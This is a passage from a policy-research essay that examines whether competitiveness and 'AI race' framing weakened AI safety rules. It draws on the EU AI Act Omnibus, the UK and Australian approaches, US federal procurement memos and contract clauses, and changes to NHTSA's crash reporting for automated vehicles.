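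The Commission didn't carry out a full impact assessment this time. Officials wrote that the amendments were technical and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". That is hard to accept for the delay to the high-risk rules, because officials could have compared a shorter delay, a delay only for duties that depend on missing technical standards, or the original date with lower fines at first. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the wider package presented far-reaching changes as technical and needed a proper assessment.

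The European Commission's accompanying *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that the AI amendments would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year.

| Proposed change | Estimated saving per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Governments encourage AI training for staff; companies no longer have to ensure it | €222.75 million | €1,000 for each of 222,750 companies using AI |
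| Delay the high-risk rules | €68–204 million | Missing standards raise costs by 34% |
| Centralize some supervision in the EU's AI Office | €3.7 million | 62 fewer public employees |
| Simpler paperwork for mid-sized companies | €2.5 million | €2,000 for each of 1,250 companies |
| No registration for systems in high-risk fields that their makers consider exempt | €148,500 | €100 for each of 1,485 companies |

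The training duty is the largest item, at least half of the total. The €1,000 estimate for it is rough. Of those surveyed, 36% had put the yearly cost between zero and €10,000, and officials lowered the figure because large companies were overrepresented in the survey and many firms train staff anyway.

The 34% comes from the same survey, of companies that had pledged to follow parts of the act early. It drew 44 replies. On the cost of missing standards, 20% of those answering expected an increase of over 80%, 13.33% expected 50–80%, and 26.67% expected 20–50%. The rest gave no figure. The average is 34% if we count the first group as exactly 80%, use the midpoints for the next two, and count everyone else as zero:

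0.2 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35 ≈ 34

The estimate is cautious because it counts non-answers as zero. Leaving them out would raise it to about 57%. But the percentages are possible only if the question received 15 or 30 responses, so at most 18 companies gave a figure. Those companies knew more about compliance than most, but they also stood to gain from a delay.

The European Commission made a larger claim in public. Its *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) says that the whole digital package, including changes to data and cybersecurity rules, could save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. That total matches the package's one-off savings plus three years of its annual savings, and the annual figure includes the top estimate of €204 million for the AI delay. The delay therefore contributes €612 million over three years, but the Commission proposed to give companies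 at most 16 extra months, which is too short to save €204 million every year until 2029.

The staff analysis gives no figures for the effects on safety and rights. Officials expected no change in safety because the act would cover the same systems with the same requirements, but they didn't account for the months when the requirements wouldn't apply. They conceded that the delay could postpone the act's benefits for rights. They called this proportionate because applying the rules without standards might be unworkable or extremely expensive, which would restrict the freedom to conduct a business. The proposal's explanatory text omits this concession and says the act's effect on fundamental rights would not change.

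A separate competitiveness check gives the whole package two plus signs for companies' costs, two for innovation, and one each for small firms and international competitiveness. Its main example for the international score is stronger protection of trade secrets, which is not one of the AI amendments. The 2021 assessment used plus signs to compare options on safety and rights too.

A break-even analysis was worth doing, and the Commission's own numbers would have made it possible. The registration duty would break even if it prevented €148,500 of harm a year across the EU. The training duty would break even if it prevented one €100,000 mistake a year for every 100 companies. Applying the high-risk rules without standards would cost at most €804 million a year (the original maximum of €600 million plus the extra €204 million), or under €2 per EU resident. The rules might not prevent that much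 harm in their first year, especially if companies didn't know how to comply.

### The delay agreed in 2026

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research guide updated in October 2026, gives the new dates.

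| Duties | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

The Commission had proposed delaying the marking requirement for AI-generated content until February 2027, but legislators shortened the delay by two months. They also added prohibitions, which took effect on December 2, 2026. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains that the Omnibus expands restrictions on non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A study that counted the Omnibus simply as deregulation would miss both decisions.

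An earlier topic model showed EU texts moving towards enforcement, but the Omnibus left regulators with fewer high-risk duties to enforce in the meantime. The obvious cause is the lack of standards. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. A company that follows an official standard can presume it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Without one, it has to work out for itself what adequate testing means. The Council's compromise text also cited slow preparations by national authorities as a cause, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*.

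Missing standards are therefore another confounder. The EU might have delayed the high-risk rules even if nobody had worried about competitiveness. But missing standards don't explain the proposed cuts to training and registration, because a company can train its staff or fill in a form without a technical standard. The registration proposal would have removed a disclosure duty that cost €100 per company. This is also evidence against the real competition hypothesis, which predicts that officials will keep cheap duties.

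The political decision to simplify also came before the final analysis. In October 2025 the EU's national leaders called on the Commission to "swiftly bring forward" more simplification packages, including one on digital rules, for the sake of competitiveness. The Commission published its proposal less than four weeks later. Its officials had been consulting companies for months, so they didn't invent the problems to fit the request, but they were unlikely to conclude that the rules should stay the same.

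The evidence for the changed coverage hypothesis is mixed. Legislators postponed duties that would protect people from biased hiring and lending software, but kept the rules for the most powerful general-purpose models in force. However, those rules already applied, and companies had a code of practice for following them. The new prohibitions concern sexual abuse, which has little to do with national security or a race with China.

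### Binding options in Britain and Australia

The government's *UK AI regulation impact assessment* compared doing nothing with three forms of regulation. Existing regulators could follow advisory principles, they could have a legal duty to consider those principles with support from a central team, or a new central regulator could enforce legal requirements on AI systems. Only the last option, which officials labeled "do maximum", would have put new AI-specific requirements directly on the systems.

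In a March 2023 white paper subtitled "a pro-innovation approach", the UK government started with advisory principles and expected to add a duty on regulators later. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticized most earlier studies, including the one behind the EU's 2021 assessment, for estimating only compliance costs. It also called for estimates of effects on small firms, consumer prices, trust and market uncertainty. Even with those estimates, an assessment would be incomplete unless it also put a monetary value on the accidents or discrimination a rule might prevent.

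Britain also has a growth duty under the Deregulation Act 2015, which requires many regulators to consider the desirability of promoting economic growth in their work. The government extended the duty to the communications regulator, Ofcom, in 2024, and a 2025 law separately requires the data protection regulator to consider innovation and competition. These duties can affect how regulators enforce AI rules even if the text of the rules never changes, because an inspector deciding whether to investigate a company has to consider growth as well as harm. Comparing versions of a law would not detect this effect on enforcement.

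However, the duty may not have much effect. A regulator can consider growth and still impose a fine, and under official guidance the duty doesn't excuse companies that break the rules. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar enforcement decisions before and after a regulator became subject to the duty.

Australia came closer to binding rules. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. It suggested imposing them through changes to existing laws, a framework law with related amendments, or a new AI act. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had reviewed existing laws for gaps. The commission estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over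 ten years. The National AI Plan of December 2025 left out the mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws and a new AI safety institute.

The A$116 billion is an estimate of what AI could add, not what the guardrails would cost. If the guardrails reduced that gain by 1%, they would cost A$1.16 billion over the decade. If they increased trust and adoption, they might cost nothing overall. The figure supports the case against the guardrails only when combined with an estimate of how much they would slow adoption. The sequence of events is consistent with the lost ground hypothesis, but also with a reasonable preference for checking existing laws before adding new ones.

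### The case for cost and competitiveness tests

Cost tests can prevent waste. For example, legislators added the AI Act's training duty to the Commission's original proposal, so the 2021 assessment didn't cover it. Officials later estimated its cost at over €220 million a year and concluded that it wasn't achieving its aim. An early estimate might have led to a narrower duty. The Omnibus proposal kept a requirement that people overseeing high-risk systems have the necessary training.

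Competitiveness is also a legitimate public interest. Workers lose wages when companies close or move, and patients lose out if a useful medical product never reaches the market. A safety rule that costs a lot and prevents little harm is bad policy regardless of competition with China. The objection to these impact statements is that they measure competitiveness in euros but describe safety only in words.

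Making companies more competitive doesn't always require weaker duties. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Structural Challenges of EU Digital Legislation and Targeted Simplification* argues for clearer, better coordinated rules that keep the EU's high standard of protection. In the survey behind the savings estimates, 72% of respondents chose a single platform for guidance and compliance tools as the most helpful step the Commission could take, and small firms emphasized practical support more than changes to the law.

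Critics who think the AI Act is too strict aren't satisfied with the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only gained time. A full assessment would have had to consider that companies will still face most of the same burden in December 2027 if the high-risk duties are excessive, and that people will have gone without protection for 16 months if the duties are worthwhile.

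### A missing dataset

Researchers have for years scored impact assessments on other subjects, using criteria such as whether officials put a monetary value on the benefits and compared alternatives. No well-known study has done this for a set of AI rules. The EU, British and Australian cases are too few and too different to show that competitiveness language changes the result.

A useful dataset would record whether each statement uses race or competitiveness language, how many binding options officials considered, which effects they gave a monetary value, and which option they preferred. Researchers would also need the date of the political decision, to separate statements that informed the decision from those written to defend it. The most revealing cases would be those where officials put a monetary value on both compliance costs and severe harms. If officials in these cases still preferred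 strict options less often when the statement mentioned a race, missing monetary values couldn't explain the difference.

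## Government purchasing rules before and after the change in language

Governments also set safety terms for AI when they buy it. A purchasing rule applies to every supplier that wants the contract, so it works without a new law, and officials can rewrite it in months. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) describes procurement as "how AI enters government" and as the first line of defense for using it responsibly.

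In September 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, told federal agencies what to demand from AI suppliers. Its memo (OMB, 2024) applied from December to uses affecting people's rights or safety, and from March 23, 2025 to other new purchases. Eleven days later, under a new president, the office withdrew the memo.

On the same day, the office also replaced its 2024 memo on how agencies use AI. This leaves two pairs of documents from one office, each pair on the same subject and written about a year or less apart. A written instruction also links the change to race framing. According to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025), President Trump's order of January 23, 2025 told the office to bring the 2024 use memo into line with a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Researchers rarely have such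 clear evidence that the framing came first. But the president and the governing party had changed three days before the order, so the comparison can more easily show how the duties changed than why they did.

None of the four memos covers AI in national security systems, where competition with China would matter most.

### Race and competitiveness terms in the four memos

OMB's 2024 memo on agency use of AI was titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Executive Office of the President's 2025 memo on the same subject is titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The 2024 purchasing memo, which had "Responsible Acquisition" in its title, was replaced by OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). None of the four titles mentions a race,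 but the 2025 titles have "public trust" in place of "risk management" and "efficient" in place of "responsible".

The counts below cover the sections on purposes and duties, without the definitions and lists of covered uses.

| Memo | "Dominance" | "Competitiveness" | China or a race to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency use, 2024 (M-24-10) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Purchasing, 2024 (M-24-18) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agency use, 2025 (M-25-21) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
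| Purchasing, 2025 (M-25-22) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

That is a small change for documents that follow an order about global dominance. The word "dominance" appears only once, in the 2025 use memo's opening sentence, which describes the order. One of that memo's three uses of "competitiveness" comes almost word for word from the 2024 memo's stated hope that AI would "grow economic competitiveness in a way that benefits people across the United States". The later version adds "American" before "economic".

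As with the state bills, counting the word "race" would be misleading, because the word appears only in the 2024 use memo, where it refers to a protected characteristic. "Competition" is common in both purchasing memos, but it nearly always means competition between suppliers for government contracts.

The new language is mostly about bureaucracy. The 2025 memo on AI use tells agencies to lessen "the burden of bureaucratic restrictions". When the White House (2025) announced the memos, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". When the White House announced the earlier purchasing memo in *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024), it promised innovation and competition "while managing risks".

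Competitiveness supports only one of the duties, an instruction worded identically in both 2025 memos that agencies should buy American and maximize their use of AI "developed and produced in the United States". This instruction affects which vendor gets the contract but doesn't change how safe the product has to be.

### The practices agencies must follow

The 2024 use memo listed nine minimum practices for AI that affects rights or safety, and six more for AI that affects rights. The 2025 memo lists seven practices for a single category, "high-impact" AI. Under both memos, the practices apply when an AI system's output is a principal basis for an important decision or action, such as granting a loan or controlling traffic.

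| Practice | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Agency should not use the AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Adds a cost analysis and the signature of the official accepting the risk | Kept, without the benefit test |
| Testing before use | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Independent review | Separate practice | Part of the impact assessment | Merged |
| Monitoring | Human review at least once a year | Periodic human review, where feasible | Kept, but looser |
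| Training for staff | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Human oversight | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Human review and appeal | For AI affecting rights | For all high-impact AI, when appropriate | Kept and widened |
| Public involvement | Consult affected communities | Offer a way to send feedback, where appropriate | Weakened |
| Discrimination | Compare results across demographic groups and reduce disparities | Describe data on protected groups and plans to prevent unlawful discrimination | Mostly removed |
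| Plain-language public notice | Yes | No, though agencies still publish a list of their AI uses | Removed |
| Notice to people whom a decision harms | Yes | No | Removed |
| Choice of a human instead of AI | Yes, where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible | Removed |
| Waiver | Chief AI officer gives written reasons | Same | Kept |
| Exemption for pilot projects | No | Yes, if small and short | Added |

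Of the 15 practices, six kept their own heading, and the budget office merged four into others. Two shrank a lot (public consultation and the discrimination assessment), and three disappeared. Counting only the headings would exaggerate the loss, because it would show a fall from 15 practices to seven.

Some strong duties survived the change in language. An agency still has to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. It must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes more continuity than change in the 2025 memos, and the wording supports that. The 63-word sentence that lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a practice is identical in both memos on AI use. The National Law Review lists waivers among the key differences in the 2025 memos, but agencies could already grant them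 on the same terms.

The lost duties required agencies to tell people that AI was involved or to let them avoid it. If an agency refuses a woman a benefit, she can still ask for a human review, but the memo no longer requires the agency to tell her that software influenced the refusal. Other laws may entitle her to reasons, but she is less likely to find an error if she doesn't know about the software. Colorado made nearly the opposite choice in 2026, when it kept notice and human review but dropped impact assessments. Race framing may have pushed both governments towards weaker rules, but they dropped different protections.

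Agencies also got more time. Without an extension or waiver, they had to follow the old practices by December 1, 2024, or stop using the AI. The new memo gave them until April 2026 to document the new practices.

Officials can also narrow a duty without changing its text. The 2025 memo presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for decisions about federal jobs, including screening and hiring. In August 2026 the government's personnel agency said that AI that only supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). That may be a fair reading of "principal basis", since sorting applications doesn't necessarily decide who gets the job, but a tool that ranks someone 400th can end her chances before a person reads her application.

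### The terms suppliers must accept

The purchasing memos changed more than the use memos. Several of the 2024 purchasing terms had qualifiers such as "where appropriate" or "to the greatest extent practicable", so the old rules were less strict than a list without those qualifiers suggests.

| Contract term | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the agency's minimum practices | Yes | Yes | Kept |
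| Regular evaluation using the agency's own data | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| No training of commercial models on agency data without consent | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Agency's freedom to disclose test results | Yes | Internally only | Narrowed |
| Notice before the supplier adds AI features | Agencies should require it | Agencies should consider requiring it | Weakened |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours, or promptly according to severity | No | Removed |
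| Results of tests for discrimination | Where appropriate | No | Removed |
| Results of red-teaming for general-purpose generative AI | Yes | No | Removed |
| Marks identifying realistic AI-generated images, audio and video | For general-purpose generative AI | No | Removed |
| Preference for American products | No | Yes | Added |

The 2024 memo encouraged agencies to ask for the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system behave badly. The results would cover nine categories of risk, including information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The office dropped the weapons test along with the ones on bias. This does not fit well with the changed coverage hypothesis, which predicts that race framing will protect duties about weapons.

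The 2025 purchasing memo tells agencies to test products before choosing one, to the greatest extent practicable. The 2024 version asked agencies to withhold their evaluation data from the supplier "to the extent practicable", and the 2025 memo removes that qualifier. It does not prevent agencies from requiring incident reports in their own contracts.

Still, the two pairs show a fairly clear pattern. Most duties on agencies survived at least in part, while suppliers lost several duties to disclose problems. This fits the decoration hypothesis, which would predict that the government wanted to reduce burdens on companies. It fits the real competition hypothesis less well, because a company has to investigate a serious malfunction anyway, and telling the customer about it adds little cost.

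Federal law also limits how much the budget office can change these rules. Congress had required guidance on agencies' use of AI and a way to align contracts with that guidance, and both 2025 memos cite those statutes. Some duties may have survived because officials had to include something to satisfy the statutes, whatever they thought about the AI race.

### The "woke AI" order and the new contract clause

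In July 2025 Trump issued an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that required agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The budget office issued instructions for contracts that December. The order addresses political bias in what models produce and doesn't rely on competition with China as a justification. The administration called state rules on model outputs a threat to American leadership, but it used federal contracts to set its own.

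The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared contracts, then wrote a standard AI clause. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defines "American AI Systems" as those "developed and produced in the United States", wording copied from the 2025 purchasing memo, which it cites. Within a year, a policy that the budget office had justified by competitiveness became a definition in a draft contract clause.

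The draft would also have let the government use a supplier's system "for any lawful Government purpose". GSA pulled back from that in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still objected to the unbiased AI principles and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

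The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued it as a deviation from its own regulations, which let contracting officers use it before any formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly gone and that suppliers need only make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. When the government ends an order for cause, GSA also now caps what the supplier can owe for shutting down the system at 25% of the order's value. Nvidia had argued that duties should follow government data rather than depend on who made the model, and the final clause applies to subcontractors only if they handle such data. GSA's spokesperson said the agency had used the feedback to reduce duplicate burdens and make the clause more workable.

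But suppliers also gained safety duties. They must tell the government within seven days if a material change weakens a model's safety guardrails, increases bias or makes its answers less truthful. The government may test the model for safety, among other things, and can suspend its use at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, adds that suppliers have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause.

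Part of the disclosure duty that the budget office dropped in April 2025 returned 18 months later, under the same president. The old duty covered serious harm and malfunctions, while the 72-hour deadline in the new one covers breaches of contract. A model could malfunction badly without any change to its guardrails. Even so, the lost ground hypothesis doesn't predict that an administration committed to dominance would restore any of that duty.

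Companies sometimes ask for more rules. In October 2026 the government still had no acquisition rule on how agencies may use AI to judge bids, and industry and legal experts were asking for standards, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). In this case, a faulty system could harm the companies themselves.

### Defense contracts and permitted uses

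Military purchasing uses much stronger race language. In his January 2026 AI strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for American military AI dominance and argued that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfectly aligned systems. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into the department's AI contracts. This wording prevents suppliers from forbidding uses that the law allows.

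Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which can shut it out of defense work. The designation was still in place in September, even though Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

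A supplier's usage policy isn't a risk provision in the sense used here, because the company writes it and can change it. But it can prevent harm where no statute does, and the Pentagon's position would remove it. This is the strongest evidence for the lost ground hypothesis in the purchasing record, because one document contains both the argument about speed and the instruction to remove limits. A reasonable argument for the wording, unrelated to China, is that elected governments, not their contractors, should decide how armed forces act within the law. The strength of that argument depends on how well the law covers new uses of AI.

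Civilian and military purchasing terms have since diverged. GSA gave up its broad license in June, although its final clause overrides any conflicting supplier policy. Three weeks after GSA mostly dropped the language of the "woke AI" order, the Pentagon told its buyers to support truth-seeking and ideological neutrality (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Both agencies answer to the same president and heard the same talk of an AI race, so something else must explain the difference. GSA had taken two rounds of public comments on its clause.

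### State, city and foreign purchasing rules

California's rules combine competitiveness language with safety duties. Governor Newsom's executive order of September 2023 describes the state as a world leader in generative AI and directs officials to write purchasing guidelines. The guidelines, published in March 2024, require state bodies to assess the risks of a generative AI product before buying it and suppliers to disclose whether their product contains the technology. The findings clauses in California's frontier bills use similar competitiveness language, which did not prevent new duties in either case.

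Cities have less bargaining power than the federal government, so some share their contract wording. The GovAI Coalition, which San José started in 2023, offers local governments templates that include a fact sheet for suppliers to describe a system's data and performance. The coalition's purpose is responsible use of AI, and the idea of a national race plays little part in its work. Software that detects reused text would find many copies of such templates, which would show cooperation among buyers rather than lobbying by sellers. No well-known study has searched state and city rules for wording from the federal memos. Shared duties such as risk assessment are weak evidence of copying, because almost every framework includes them.

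Amsterdam wrote standard terms for buying algorithms in 2018, and the EU used them as the starting point for its model contract clauses, which experts updated in 2025. The fuller version follows the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The clauses are voluntary, but a city that uses them can hold a supplier to these duties now, even though the EU has delayed the corresponding legal requirements until at least December 2027.

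Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people. Departments must also give notice and explain how to challenge a decision, and a person must make the final decision in the highest-impact cases. The directive's stated aims are to reduce risk and make decisions more accurate and efficient. Canada used competitiveness language freely in its 2025 consultation on a national AI strategy, so a government can talk about AI champions and still keep strict rules for its own departments.

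### Weakening, decoration or changed coverage

The American record supports the view that the rules weakened somewhat, mainly in what suppliers must disclose and what agencies must tell the public, but not that duties collapsed generally. The decoration hypothesis explains the civilian documents best, because they contain very little race framing, their stated target is bureaucracy, and GSA softened several terms after companies objected. It explains the "woke AI" duties less well, because the administration imposed those on companies that disliked them.

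What the purchasing rules cover changed, but only partly as the hypothesis predicts. Duties on discrimination shrank, a preference for American products appeared, and tests for weapons information disappeared from the purchasing memo. The main new subject was ideology, and party politics explains that choice better than competition with China does.

Party is also the hardest confounder to remove from the comparison of 2024 and 2025. A researcher could reduce it by comparing the 2025 memos with Trump's order of December 2020, which set nine principles for trustworthy AI in government and which both memos still cite. The president and party would then be the same, and the researcher could check whether the duties weakened as the talk of dominance grew. The 2020 order is much less detailed than the memos, so the comparison would work for broad subjects such as transparency but not for deadlines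 or contract terms.

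## Race language in the rules of sector regulators

Carmakers and medical software firms can't avoid their sector's regulator the way a company can turn down a government contract. When a regulator changes a rule, officials usually explain it in a press statement, give a legal reason that has to stand up in court, and write the operative text. Race language may appear only in the press statement. That could mean it had no effect, or that lawyers kept it out of the legal text because the safety statute doesn't mention competition with China. Two American agencies, one for road safety and one for medicines and medical devices, have recently made changes that allow a comparison.

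### Crash reports from automated vehicles

On April 24, 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a framework for automated vehicles. He said the country was "in a race with China to out-innovate" and promised to "slash red tape" and move towards a single national standard (US Department of Transportation, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Automated Vehicle Framework*, 2025). His statement combines race framing with complaints about regulatory burden and a patchwork of state laws, but the first of the framework's three principles is the safety of automated vehicles already on public roads.

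On the same day the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety agency within Duffy's department, amended its order on crash reporting. Since 2021 the agency has required named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was on at impact or in the 30 seconds before. The order covers automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers Level 2 systems, the kind in most Teslas on the road, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays alert.

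NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) mentions neither China nor a race. Its legal basis is a statute that charges the agency with reducing traffic accidents, deaths and injuries and lets it demand reports from companies. The stated reason for the changes is to keep the safety benefits of reporting while "reducing unnecessary burdens". Peter Simshauser, the agency's chief counsel, signed the order but described the changes differently in the press release that day, saying they would let manufacturers "develop faster".

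The table below draws on NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, in which officials justify the reporting burden, and on the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Crash or report | Before June 16, 2025 | Since June 16, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | Within 1 day, updated by day 10 | Within 5 days, updated the next month if there is news | Slower |
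| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Same, if the crash involved one | Within 5 days, if a vehicle struck one | Slower, perhaps narrower |
| Airbag deployment | Within 5 days | Within 5 days | Kept |
| Tow-away, automated driving system | Within 5 days | Within 5 days | Kept |
| Tow-away, Level 2 system, with no other trigger | Within 5 days | No report | Dropped |
| Minor crash, automated driving system | Monthly | Monthly, unless damage is $1,000 or less and another vehicle hit the automated one | Narrowed |
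| Month with no crashes | Report confirming it | No report | Dropped |
| Crash involving several companies | Each reports | Usually one reports | Reduced |

The maker of a Level 2 car no longer has to tell the agency when the car hits a wall and has to be towed, unless an airbag opens or someone dies or goes to hospital. For minor crashes of automated driving systems, the company itself judges whether the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

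### The agency's case for dropping the reports

NHTSA had practical reasons for most of these cuts. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff on call through weekends and holidays, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted officials directly after a particularly serious crash. Duplicate reports added little and sometimes confused investigators, who couldn't immediately tell that a report described a crash they already knew about.

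NHTSA defended the new limit on reporting minor crashes in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order's approval. The agency wrote that, after reviewing thousands of reports, it believed "fender bender" incidents were less likely to give it anything to act on. The new limit mainly excludes crashes in which another driver hit a stationary automated car.

Outside researchers confirm that many of the old reports were about trivial events. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, used the data to compare vehicles that need no human driver with human-driven ones. IIHS (2026) discarded 25% of the records because the event was off the public road, involved manual driving or wasn't a crash. It then discarded 78% of the rest because they were milder than the crashes people typically report to the police, which left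 about one record in six. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024. Between 12% and 36% were serious enough to compare with police-reported crashes, depending on the definition. The two estimates that rely on companies' written accounts, 28% and 36%, may be too low, because the accounts sometimes omit facts, such as an airbag deployment, that the company recorded elsewhere on the form.

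In *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026), the association, which represents state licensing agencies, objected that a crash too minor for the police can still reveal a defect. A car that fails to avoid someone else's mistake may have faulty detection software, and a pattern of small failures can be the first sign. The argument is sound, but the association overstated how many crashes the new rule exempts, since a crash with more than $1,000 of damage still counts whoever caused it.

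A recent investigation shows that minor crashes can matter. NHTSA examined 16 crashes of cars using Avride's software, only one of which involved an injury, which was minor. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the cars changed lanes into the path of other vehicles and hit stationary objects. Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August 2026. The amended order would still cover most crashes of this type, because it requires a report whenever the automated car strikes something. It might not cover a crash in which Avride's car cut in and the other driver hit it, if the damage was small.

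NHTSA's case is weakest for its decision to drop the tow-away trigger for Level 2 cars while keeping it for automated vehicles. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did, even though the automated one was usually stationary when hit. Jang attributes this to fleet operators collecting any car that can't resume driving itself, whatever the damage. A private owner of a Level 2 car has less reason to have it towed if it still runs, so a tow is probably a better sign of damage for Level 2 cars than for automated vehicles.

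### Reports before and after the change

The estimated drop in reports was modest. NHTSA told the Associated Press that 8% of all crashes reported under the old rules were Level 2 tow-aways with no other trigger, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla could benefit most from new rules* (2025). The Center for Auto Safety's *Revised Crash Reporting Rules Ease Burden on Tesla* puts the share at 12% of Tesla's own reports, or 240 of 2,030 since 2021. Both figures could be too low, because companies had left the tow-away column mostly blank.

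The number of Level 2 reports seems to have risen since then. The Associated Press counted 1,040 Level 2 crashes in the year before the announcement. In May 2026 NHTSA estimated it would receive 3,704 Level 2 reports a year and wrote that this matched the number received under the new rules. Crashes of automated driving systems also rose, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The order changed in mid-2025, but an industry estimate of total miles driven had also doubled, from 70 million by June 2024 to 145 million by May 2025.

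Growth of this size hides the effect of the exemption. Suppose companies file 1,000 reports a year, a new rule exempts 8% of them, and driving then doubles with no change in safety. The total rises to 1,840, and anyone looking only at totals would think the rule had increased reporting. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, says that companies whose cars automatically transmit crash data report more crashes than companies that rely on customer complaints. It also says that some companies used to confuse the two kinds of system when they filed. A fair comparison would apply the new criteria to the old reports, but this isn't possible for Level 2 because the tow-away column is blank.

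The savings for companies are easier to estimate. NHTSA expects the reporting burden to fall from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. At the agency's average labor cost of $126.29 an hour, that would save about $1.5 million a year, or roughly $14,000 for each of the 110 companies it expects to cover. Some of the saving comes from better estimates and more experienced staff, not from the amendment. Carmakers argue that the agency's count is too low because they must also review crashes that turn out not to need a report. But even a saving ten times larger would hardly affect a contest with China over self-driving cars. The real competition hypothesis therefore explains the cuts poorly, though dropping an inexpensive reporting duty is reasonable if nobody uses the information.

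### Who wanted the change

Companies had asked for lighter reporting long before Duffy mentioned China. The previous amendment, made in 2023 under President Biden, included some changes the industry had originally sought, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). Several commenters had told NHTSA that the one-day deadline was burdensome and made errors more likely. The agency could have lightened reporting in 2025 for the reasons it gave, even if Duffy had not mentioned China at the announcement.

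Tesla had the most to gain from the Level 2 exemption. It accounted for more than 800 of the 1,040 crashes in the Associated Press count, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, was then a senior adviser to President Trump. Musk had complained that the reporting rules were unfair to Tesla because its cars log more miles with such systems than anyone else's. Tesla's shares rose nearly 10% the day after the announcement. This evidence of influence is circumstantial, and NHTSA denied favoring any type of system. The department also didn't go as far as Tesla's critics feared. It kept the reporting program, which one of Trump's transition teams had reportedly recommended ending, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025).

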